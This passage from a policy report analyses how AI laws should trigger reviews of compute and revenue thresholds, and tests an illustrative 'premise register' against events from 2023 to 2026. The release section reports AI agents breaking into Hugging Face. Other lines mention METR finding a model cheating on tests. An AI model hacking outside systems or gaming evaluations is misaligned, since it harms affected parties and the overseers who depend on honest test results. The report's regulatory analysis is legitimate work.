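An unusual rule made this possible. Once the parties adopt an adjustment to the controls on a chemical the treaty already covers, it binds all of them after about six months, without ratification by any parliament. If they can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in October 2016 to add HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and that amendment took effect in 2019.

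The EU has a similar division. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation, but replacing training compute with a completely different basis for the strict tier could require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Under SB 53, only the legislature can make either kind of change.

New scientific findings put pressure on governments to tighten the treaty. Measurements over Antarctica in 1987 linked the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was declining over the Northern Hemisphere too. That month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced it would stop making them. Chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements, so stricter limits threatened them less than before.

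### How far three cases go

In each case, pressure from outside the responsible agency made it harder to delay. Exporters were losing sales, campaigners could go to court, and governments faced strong evidence of a worsening danger while industry had substitutes to sell. France, Germany and several experts have also put pressure on the EU over its threshold, but nobody could point to a missed deadline. This fits the view that review clauses need a date and someone able to enforce it, though three cases are too few to show how often such clauses work.

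These programmes are also a biased sample. People still write about them because they lasted and changed, and McCray, Oye and Petersen's survey suggests that most regulation never had a comparable plan. A fair test would take every law with a review clause and count how many reviews happened on time and led to a change. It would also need similar laws without such a clause, since some rules would have changed anyway.

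Other cases could have given a different impression. American export controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later, after Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. The same department had steadily loosened its older controls on computers. Whether it tightened or loosened a control depended more on what officials feared at the time than on the kind of threshold.

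The lead and computer rules also differed in whether their subject changed over time. A given amount of lead did the same damage to a child in 2008 as in 1978, so new research improved the EPA's knowledge of a harm that had stayed the same. The computer controls covered a technology that kept changing, and officials could justify higher thresholds because rivals could increasingly buy similar machines elsewhere. AI laws face both situations because some abilities stay dangerous after newer models overtake the first model to have them, and others may not. The Commission therefore can't determine from past reviews whether to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold.

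## Designing a trigger, and whether loosening and tightening should differ

A review trigger is a condition that obliges an authority to reconsider a rule. Legislators have to choose that condition and decide what happens if the authority does nothing. A better-written clause could give the EU a date for reviewing its compute threshold, or let California's yearly reviews lead directly to a change.

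### Four designs

The simplest trigger is a fixed calendar, under which an authority reviews the rule at set intervals, whatever has happened in between. If a premise is equally likely to fail at any time, the next review comes on average six months after the failure with yearly reviews, or two and a half years after it with reviews every five years.

A fixed review schedule requires little of the legislature, but agencies can easily neglect it. McCray and colleagues started their survey with 32 reported American attempts to revisit old rules. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one.

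Under automatic indexing, the law contains a formula and the threshold moves whenever the formula's input does, so the authority has nothing to decide. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small example from SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The only way of updating the definitions in its final draft was an adjustment for inflation. Inflation suits a formula because a public agency measures it and no AI developer can influence it.

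Training compute is harder to index. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. In its median forecast, 14 to 16 new models would exceed that threshold each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the yearly number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours a threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only a few systems.

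But a threshold indexed to the largest training run soon stops covering dangerous capabilities it once covered. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario. After two years the threshold is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP now takes 1.1 × 10^24, about a 190th of the new threshold. Indexing to algorithmic efficiency instead would cut the threshold to a third each year and keep covering that capability, but it would also cover far more models. The formula therefore determines which models the law covers, and companies will lobby hardest while legislators are writing the formula.

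In the third design, the authority must start a review when an indicator crosses a set value. For example, a review might begin within 30 days if a model below the compute threshold matches the models above it on a test of dangerous ability. This can be much faster than waiting for a scheduled review, but the authority may still leave the rule unchanged.

The fourth design specifies both the indicator and the change to the rule. Once the indicator crosses its threshold, the change takes effect on a set date, perhaps six months later, so the authority can no longer keep the existing rule by delaying. To stop the change, it must publish a reasoned decision.

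A default can loosen or tighten the law without further action by legislators. The International Center for Law & Economics, which argues that governments should regulate only when the benefits exceed the costs, wants future AI rules to have sunset clauses, which loosen the law by ending a rule unless somebody renews it. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes a default that tightens the law. Legislators would pass duties now that take effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work for less than a set cost. Somebody would have to measure that cost, and the companies that know it best have a reason to overstate it. Some duties would also never become cheap, such as a compulsory six-month wait before publishing a model's weights.

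| Design | Speed | Legal certainty | Exposure to lobbying | What the legislature must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Half the interval on average, plus time to decide | Known dates, unknown outcome | High around each review | A duty to review, and a power to amend if the review is to change anything |
| Automatic indexing | Immediate once the input changes | Known formula, uncertain future value | High during drafting, low afterwards | A formula |
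| Duty to review at a set value | As fast as the indicator, plus time to decide | Companies can watch the indicator, but the outcome is open | High over both the reading and the decision | A named indicator, with the same duty and power as for a calendar |
| Default change | As fast as the indicator, plus a notice period | Companies know the likely change in advance | Concentrated on the decision to stop the change | Advance approval of the change and a power to stop it |

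Legislators can combine these designs. Scheduled reviews are useful even alongside a good indicator, because they can catch changes that no indicator measures. Default changes work better for narrow adjustments, such as a new number, than for replacing the whole measure, because nobody can specify a replacement years ahead.

### What the two mistakes cost

An authority that receives a warning can make two mistakes. It can tighten a rule that was already strong enough, at a cost of F to companies and their customers. Or it can leave a rule that is too weak, at a cost of M to the public. Let p be the probability that the rule is too weak. The expected cost of tightening is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of leaving the rule alone is p × M. Tightening is the better choice when

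p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger does nine times as much harm as a needless tightening, then F = 1 and M = 9, and the cut-off is 10%. The authority should tighten above that cut-off, even if it thinks the rule is probably fine.

Suppose the stricter rule is in force and a company asks for the weaker one back. The weaker rule is the better choice only if the chance that it is too weak is below 10%, so the authority should be more than 90% confident that it is strong enough before agreeing. An official who asks for little evidence before tightening and a lot before loosening may look biased, but could be applying the same 10% cut-off to both.

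The cut-off depends only on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, 1% if a missed danger is 99 times worse than a needless tightening, and 90% if a needless tightening is nine times worse than a missed danger. Choosing this ratio is a decision about values, so the legislature should make it.

M should include only the harm that the stricter rule would prevent. If the rule would prevent only half of that harm, M falls from 9 to 4.5 and the cut-off rises to 18%. F also depends on the duty, since filing a report costs a company much less than delaying a release. Weaker evidence can therefore justify a reporting duty, provided somebody acts on the reports.

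Leveson would distrust p, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. But applying the formula only requires judging whether p is above or below the cut-off. Legislators can also make that judgement when they choose the indicator's value, so that officials don't have to argue about probabilities during an emergency.

### When the reading is wrong

An indicator can cross its trigger value by chance. Suppose an authority reads it every quarter, and each reading has a 10% chance of being a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Over ten years, at least one is almost certain. Officials who repeatedly review a rule and find it sound are likely to start dismissing the alarms.

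Requiring two consecutive readings removes most false alarms. If each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, two consecutive readings have a 1% chance of both being wrong. Four quarters contain three such pairs, so the chance of a false alarm in a year is a little under 3%. Over ten years it is about 30%.

Errors in AI measurements often aren't independent. METR's statistical mistake inflated the scores of strong models until March 2026, so a second reading before then would have had the same error. If a false alarm has a 60% chance of being followed by another, the yearly chance of two in a row rises to about 11%. A second source helps only if it makes its own measurements.

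Waiting for a second reading also delays the response. If the indicator detects every real failure, the added delay is one quarter. If it detects a failure with probability d in each quarter, the average number of readings needed is 1/d for one alarm and (1 + d)/d² for two in a row. With d = 0.8, that is 3.75 months for one alarm and about 8.4 months for two. The fifth developer matched OpenAI's o1 in a little over seven months, so a dangerous ability could spread to five companies before the second alarm.

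Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose the authority starts with a 5% belief that the premise has failed, and the indicator detects a failure 80% of the time. After one alarm, the probability becomes

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%

After two independent alarms it is 77%. An authority with a cut-off of 10% should therefore tighten after the first alarm, while one with a cut-off of 50% should wait for the second. A law can use both cut-offs, so that the first alarm triggers temporary steps, such as requiring developers to hand over test results, and the second triggers a lasting change.

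#### Separate values for tightening and loosening

A single trigger value causes trouble when the indicator stays close to it, as METR's correction to its result for Claude Opus 4.6 and Epoch AI's rescoring of Google's model both showed.

Heating controls avoid this by using two temperatures. The boiler might come on at 19 degrees and go off at 21, so a small change between those temperatures doesn't switch it on or off. A law could likewise cover a developer once it comes within 3.5 points of the leader on Epoch AI's index, and release it only after it falls more than seven points behind. Google would then have stayed covered after the June rescoring.

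Switching costs give a reason for the gap. Let S be the cost of changing the rule in either direction, including new guidance and rewritten compliance plans. Tightening is then worthwhile only if p is above (F + S)/(F + M), and loosening only if p is below (F − S)/(F + M). With F = 1, M = 9 and S = 0.5, the authority should tighten above 15%, loosen below 5%, and keep the current rule in between.

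The gap also needs to be wider than the indicator's usual error. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that trigger values set far enough apart to allow for it would hardly ever lead to a change. A legislature with such a noisy indicator should use it only to start a review.

### Raising a threshold is loosening

In 2025 the European Commission planned to "update" its compute threshold, while France and Germany wanted it raised. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, ten times the present figure. Raising the threshold would remove duties that now apply to some models, so "update" makes the change sound more neutral than it is.

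*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* shows that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two of them were above 10^26. At that time, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from about 28 of the 30. The median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, so the same change would remove it from about half. These counts cover models worldwide, and the AI Act doesn't apply to all of them, but the share losing the presumption clearly falls over time.

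Changing the number would not make any of those models less dangerous. It would be like raising the alarm temperature at Bhopal, which stopped the alarm but did not cool the chemical.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, and the models below it become more capable as methods improve. The usual defence of raising the threshold, that this only restores its original scope, accounts for the first change but not the second. Weil and colleagues warn that a definition can cover too much and too little at the same time, and raising the threshold corrects only the first error while making the second worse.

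Loosening can still be right, but it needs evidence about the models between the old threshold and the new one, such as tests and months of use showing that they don't add to the dangers the law addresses. Growth in the largest training run is not evidence about those models. An authority can identify a loosening by listing every model and developer that would lose a duty. If a proposal also adds duties elsewhere, for example by covering distilled models while raising the compute threshold, the authority should judge each part separately.

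An authority can often avoid moving the threshold by exempting individual models. Weil and colleagues suggest doing this for models that have fallen out of use, or that have not materially contributed to a particular risk after months on the market. This removes the duties attached to harmless models without also removing them for models that nobody has examined.

### Should loosening be harder?

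Existing laws and bills differ on whether loosening or tightening should be harder. The EU's 2026 amendments let the Commission limit some duties for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. It can do so only where other EU law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Act has no such condition for raising the compute threshold. The FRONTIER bill in the US House would make tightening harder, because officials could raise its thresholds but never lower them.

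The main reason for making loosening harder is that some harm is permanent. Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and "potentially irreversible" harms, though experts disagree about how likely these are. A government can withdraw a needless duty next year, but it can't recall published model weights or undo an epidemic. In the decision rule, irreversibility increases M and so lowers the cut-off.

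Lobbying is another reason to treat loosening and tightening differently. The cost of a strict rule falls on a few companies that know exactly what they pay, while the benefit is spread over millions of people who may never notice it. An authority will therefore hear the case for loosening more often, and from better-prepared people. All five changes to the American computer export threshold between 1999 and 2002 raised it, which loosened the rule.

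That argument has a weakness, because large companies don't always want looser rules. LawAI acknowledges the concern that regulation favours big firms, which can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups. A leading developer might be content with a duty that keeps out its rivals, so a law that is hard to loosen in any way could protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

Burdens can also outlast the reasons for them, and postponing a duty doesn't settle whether it is needed. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, observe that every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress has been slow. They blame this partly on assigning reviews to institutions that don't fit the reviews' purpose. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU's latest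 amendments delayed excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them.

Noise makes the accumulation of duties worse. If each quarterly reading has a 10% chance of a false alarm, ten years of readings will produce four false alarms on average. Companies would then have four unnecessary sets of duties if each false alarm tightened the law and nothing loosened it.

Compliance can be expensive. LawAI cites an official estimate of $55 billion for initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law, and a working paper that found the EU's data protection law drove about a third of available apps off Google's Play Store. Those laws reached far more businesses than frontier AI laws do. The figures are most relevant to proposals that would cover small developers, who would have to spread the cost over less revenue.

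The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that waiting for information has option value, because a government that waits can decide later with more knowledge. This is a good argument when evidence will arrive before the harm. It is weaker for frontier AI, because companies hold much of the evidence, and it may never reach the government without reporting duties.

Weil and colleagues show that the burden of proof can reasonably point the other way. They suggest that a law exempting open-source systems might require stronger evidence before it starts to include them, because they consider today's systems clearly beneficial on balance. Someone more worried that published weights can't be recalled would use a larger M and reach the opposite conclusion. The decision rule shows that they disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake would do, but it can't settle who is right.

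Where the harm is irreversible, there is a strong case for requiring more evidence before loosening a rule. There is much less reason to make the procedure itself difficult, because a company with good evidence would then have no way to use it. A law could require 90% confidence before loosening and still guarantee a dated, public answer to anyone who presents the evidence. It could also let any tightening based on a single alarm lapse after a year unless the authority confirms it with new data, so that false alarms don't accumulate.

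### Objections in practice

Developers may try to manipulate an indicator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check whether companies have disclosed all relevant training runs, or whether they have avoided a threshold by distillation or by splitting training across reporting boundaries. A company could also delay publishing a result that would trigger a review.

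The best protection against manipulation is an indicator that depends on many companies. A developer that hides its result gains little if a competitor's result will cross the trigger value a month later. This works less well when only one company has reached a capability, so the authority also needs the power to demand unpublished results. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends clear and consistent rules for counting compute, and recommends that governments update these rules along with the thresholds. Otherwise a company could use an outdated counting method to keep the same model below an unchanged threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to recalibrate the compute threshold over time, which would give the authority a second measure that a company would also have to manipulate.

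Companies also need to plan. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) points out that the rule of law depends partly on stability, and cites the legal scholar Aaron Nielson's view that some "ossification" of rules can be good. A developer that has spent a year preparing a training run has a fair complaint if its duties change halfway through. In the economic model from *Environmental Regulation with Innovation and Learning*, a firm that expects the regulator to respond to new information may distort its investments to influence the next rule, so a rule that never changes works better when there is little uncertainty.

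So much about AI is uncertain that a permanent rule is risky. To make changes easier to plan for, Weil and colleagues propose regular review dates, set procedures and limits on how far an update can go. A law could, for instance, cap any single change at a factor of three and apply it only to training runs that begin after the notice period. It would still need an emergency power to override the cap, since a sudden danger could require a larger change.

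Many authorities lack the staff to run such a system. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives governments two ways to deal with a growing number of models: build capacity while making the duties lighter for less risky models, or exclude some models. Changes that take effect by default help a little, because the law can change even if an understaffed authority hasn't finished its review. But a bad change may also take effect because nobody had time to stop it.

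Money for evidence matters as much as staff. McCray and colleagues describe how Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more than it had requested to study particle pollution, which led to a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. Partly as a result, the agency moved from limiting all suspended particles to limiting those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, after studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness. An AI authority might similarly need to replace training compute with a different measure, and it would not discover this from a review that considers only where to set the compute threshold.

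The hardest dispute is over who may declare that a premise no longer holds. A government that makes this decision can ignore evidence that conflicts with its policy, but giving the decision to an outside panel lets unelected experts change companies' duties. Weil and colleagues note a related fear that an agency will stretch a law far beyond its original purpose, for example by using rules on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. They propose a purpose clause that limits updates to, for example, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk.

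At the EPA, research staff summarise the science, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. An AI law could divide the work similarly. A panel could certify whether an indicator had crossed its trigger value, and an accountable official could then decide on the response and publish the reasons. The law would have to specify the exact measurement in advance, including how to treat cheating, since each side could otherwise have picked a different one of METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. It should also require a review if the source stops publishing, since the indicator could not trigger one without new measurements.

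Outsiders also need a way to object. Since 1946, American law has let affected groups petition a federal agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain any refusal. McCray and colleagues list this right to petition among their 32 cases, but not among the five programmes that planned both to revise rules and to gather new evidence. A right to petition is most useful when the petitioner can cite a published figure that has crossed a value set in the law.

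## A worked example: a premise register tested on 2023 to 2026

A premise register is useful only if its warnings come early enough to act on. The register below is an illustration created for this report and covers an invented law.

Suppose a legislature had passed a frontier AI law in June 2024, the month the EU adopted the AI Act. Like the Act, it puts duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties begin when a developer releases a model, and the heaviest apply only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, the threshold California later chose. The law becomes enforceable in August 2026, as the EU's rules did.

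### The register

| Premise | Indicator | Source | Value that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute marks capability | Fall in the compute needed to match the best models of June 2024 | The newest published estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Tenfold |
| Few developers cross the threshold | Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP | Epoch AI's list of such models | More than ten |
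| Open-weight models stay well behind | Their average lag behind the best closed models | Epoch AI's lag estimates | Under six months |
| Danger begins at release | Cases of an unreleased model harming someone outside its developer | Developers' incident reports | One |
| Revenue marks the developers that matter | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that earned under $500 million | Epoch AI's list, with company accounts | One |

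The second table sets out who acts on each warning, and how.

| Premise | When to check | Responsible body | Planned response | Action in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Quarterly | The AI regulator | Test the ten most capable models below the threshold, then publish a decision on changing it | Hedging: a power to cover single models below the threshold |
| Developers | Quarterly | The finance ministry | Fund more inspectors, or lighten duties for models that testing has cleared | Hedging: a list of approved outside evaluators |
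| Open weights | Quarterly | An independent scientific panel | Warn hospitals, banks and software makers as soon as a closed model shows a new dangerous ability | Shaping: compulsory tests before a developer publishes weights |
| Release | Within a week of any report | A national safety institute | Extend reporting and security duties to internal use | Shaping: isolated networks for risky tests |
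| Revenue | Yearly | The tax authority | Replace revenue with spending on compute | Hedging: basic reports from every developer |

The tax authority is included because many AI developers are private companies that publish no accounts. Epoch AI keeps a database of developers' revenue, funding and computing power, but the database covers only some developers, and Epoch AI can't compel anyone to answer.

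The backward test assumes that officials know only what had been published by each date. The alarm date is when a published figure first crosses the failure value, though quarterly checks could delay the response by up to three months. A warning counts as useful if it comes within a year of the premise failing and before any related harm, and as late otherwise. A warning that later evidence contradicts is a false alarm.

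### Compute: one premise, many dates

In June 2024 officials could already read Ho and colleagues' first estimate, that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years, so the alarm comes in July 2026. Using their unrounded central estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, moves the alarm to October 2026. Their confidence interval puts it between November 2025 and spring 2028.

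Two papers in late 2025 then moved the alarm date in opposite directions. In November, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023's models, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, the lower figure is about 2.25-fold a year, and the alarm would not go off until April 2027. An even rate is doubtful, though, because the paper attributes most of the gain to two changes of method.

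In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published their estimate of a sixfold gain per year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes only 1.3 years, so the premise had failed in September. Because the register uses the newest estimate, it flags the failure in December, when the implied gain was already about fourteenfold.

An official who relied on an international summary instead would have been no better informed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, cites a 2024 study that gives a range of two to six times a year. That range implied a total gain of between threefold and nineteenfold from June 2024 to the report's publication.

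A comparison of individual models suggests that the alarm was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, came out a week after the Act's adoption. In data that Epoch AI published in October 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about a twelfth of the estimated training compute. Maverick came out in April 2025, so on this evidence the premise failed at least eight months before the alarm.

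That comparison is less reliable than it looks. DeepSeek-V3 also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using less than a tenth of Claude's compute according to Epoch AI's list from mid-2025. The October data had a lower estimate for Claude, which raised DeepSeek-V3's share to an eighth. That revision would have changed the reading from failure to no failure. Epoch AI also inferred Claude's compute from its benchmark scores, so using those scores to measure how much compute a given ability needs is partly circular.

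The table varies the failure value.

| Gain that counts as failure | Date at 3 times a year | Date at 6 times a year | Alarm using the newest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | December 2025 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Tenfold | July 2026 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Thirtyfold | July 2027 | May 2026 | May 2026 |

With a single fixed rate, raising the value from fivefold to thirtyfold delays the alarm by 12 to 20 months. In the last column the delay is only five months, because the alarm for the two lower values could not go off until a new paper came out.

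The starting point matters even more. The EU's negotiators chose a threshold that would cover GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the register could reasonably have measured gains from that model. In May 2024, DeepSeek released V2, which scored 42% on the science test GPQA Diamond against GPT-4's 33%. Epoch AI estimates that V2 used about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. With GPT-4 as the starting point, the premise had failed a month before the Act was adopted, and officials could have learned this by February 2025, when Epoch AI last updated the comparison. But V2 used 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, 2% more than a tenth of the EU's threshold, so a register that measured the gain against the threshold instead of GPT-4's own compute would not have recorded the failure.

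### Developers and revenue

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains models from twelve developers, which triggers the second alarm more than a year before the law becomes enforceable. That leaves time to hire inspectors.

The result depends heavily on setting the failure value at ten. Based on release dates, at least six of the twelve companies had already crossed the threshold when the EU adopted the Act: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The premise would therefore have been false from the first day with a failure value of five, while the twelve companies on the list would not have reached a value of fifteen.

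The estimates are also too rough for a count this close. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the law covers only models above that. Epoch AI puts Aramco's model at 1.1 × 10^25 and labels the estimate low-precision. Without those two companies, the count would be ten and the alarm would not be triggered. But Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models, and some of their developers may belong on the list.

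Forecasts would have been a worse indicator than counts. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but published estimates from that period put only a few above that level. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. A register that treated the projection as a count would still have triggered an alert that nobody could confirm.

Mistral is an immediate counterexample to the revenue premise. The company was about nine months old when it released Mistral Large in February 2024, so it can't have earned close to $500 million in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute starts from a report that Mistral spent less than €20 million on training. At €1.90 an hour, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, they performed 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

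Anyone could have done this calculation before the law passed. A warning on the first day is still useful, because the legislature can correct the revenue line before any company relies on it. But the 30% figure is an assumption. At 26%, Mistral Large falls below the threshold and there is no warning. There is also no warning if the law uses California's threshold of 10^26, because every developer known to have crossed it is large or very well funded.

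A company can also be close to the frontier while spending relatively little on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu's best model was still within a year of the leader in June 2026. The planned switch from revenue to compute spending would therefore need a low cut-off, or it would miss the same kind of company.

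### Open weights: false from the start, but nobody had measured it

Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed by about three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes the law's adoption. The premise that they trail by at least six months was therefore probably false from the start, though an official reading the figures published at the time wouldn't have known.

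In November 2024, TIME reported that Epoch AI put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B had taken around 16 months to match the first GPT-4. A one-year gap is twice the failure value, so the register would have shown that the premise still held. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap kept widening, regulators would have less reason to worry about open models, because new abilities would appear first in closed ones.

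The alarm came on 30 October 2025, when Epoch AI published an average of 3.5 months, rounded to three in its headline. Epoch had switched from comparing models on separate benchmarks to using its combined index. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, entirely below the failure value. Any cut-off from four to eleven months would have triggered the alarm on the same date, so this alarm depends less on its cut-off than the first three do.

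The result depends on what "lag" means. In June 2024 the best open models were roughly level with GPT-4. Closed models had first reached that level 15 months earlier, but GPT-4 kept the lead until the end of February 2024, only three and a half months before the open models caught up. The premise fails only if lag is measured from when GPT-4 lost the lead.

Whether the alarm goes off also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling Epoch AI's average lag gives seven months, which is too long to set off the alarm. A regulator concerned only with cyberattacks would have received a false alarm, because AISI's estimate of the hacking lag for 2025 was at least six months. With the later hacking estimates from AISI and Epoch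 AI, a six-month cut-off could have set off an alarm in July 2026 and cleared it in October.

### Danger before release

The fourth premise failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, running partly on an unreleased prototype, broke into Hugging Face. The warning was late because the indicator counts harm that has already happened. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of that month would also have triggered the indicator, and the earliest incidents it described dated from April.

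If the register had counted reports of a model breaking a test's rules, METR's June report of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered an alert before the break-in. But earlier models had cheated too, if less often, so they would probably have triggered alerts as well, and by June officials might have stopped paying attention.

The choice of harm matters here more than any number. If only deaths or billion-dollar losses count, the premise still stands.

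### The score

| Premise | Alarm | Verdict | Would another reasonable choice change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | June 2024, at adoption | Useful | Yes, no known case above 10^26 |
| Developers | Mid-2025 | Useful | Yes, from the first day to no alarm |
| Open weights | October 2025 | Late | Not with a cut-off from four to eleven months, but other tests could |
| Compute | December 2025 | Useful | Yes, from February 2025 to 2027 |
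| Release | July 2026 | Late | Only if nothing short of catastrophe counts |

The register gave three useful warnings, two late ones and no clear false alarms, though the open-weight alarm was false for hacking. All three useful warnings depended on an arbitrary choice of cut-off, starting point or estimate.

The revenue and open-weight premises appear to have been wrong from the start, so the most valuable time to check them would have been before the vote. A legislature could have commissioned a lag estimate in 2024 for far less than it costs to enforce a law for two years.

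### The advantage of knowing the outcome

Someone who already knew what happened between 2023 and 2026 chose the register's premises and every value in it. People were already criticising most of the premises by 2026, and none of them held throughout the period. A premise that held would have given the register a chance to raise a false alarm, so the absence of clear false alarms is the least trustworthy part of the score.

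A drafter in June 2024 might have chosen differently. The European Commission was still writing of "a handful of companies" that December, which suggests the drafter would have set the failure value at about five developers, and the alarm would have gone off on the first day. For danger before release, the drafter might well have required a death or serious injury, and there would have been no alarm through July 2026. With only those two changes, the register would have given no warning instead of one late warning.

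The backward test has the same weakness as Leveson's accident cases, because the important events in the record were already known. A fair test would set the premises and failure values publicly now, include some premises that most experts expect to hold, and be scored by people who did not help choose the premises or values. If alarms came at the same pace as those above, the test would take at least two years to produce a result.
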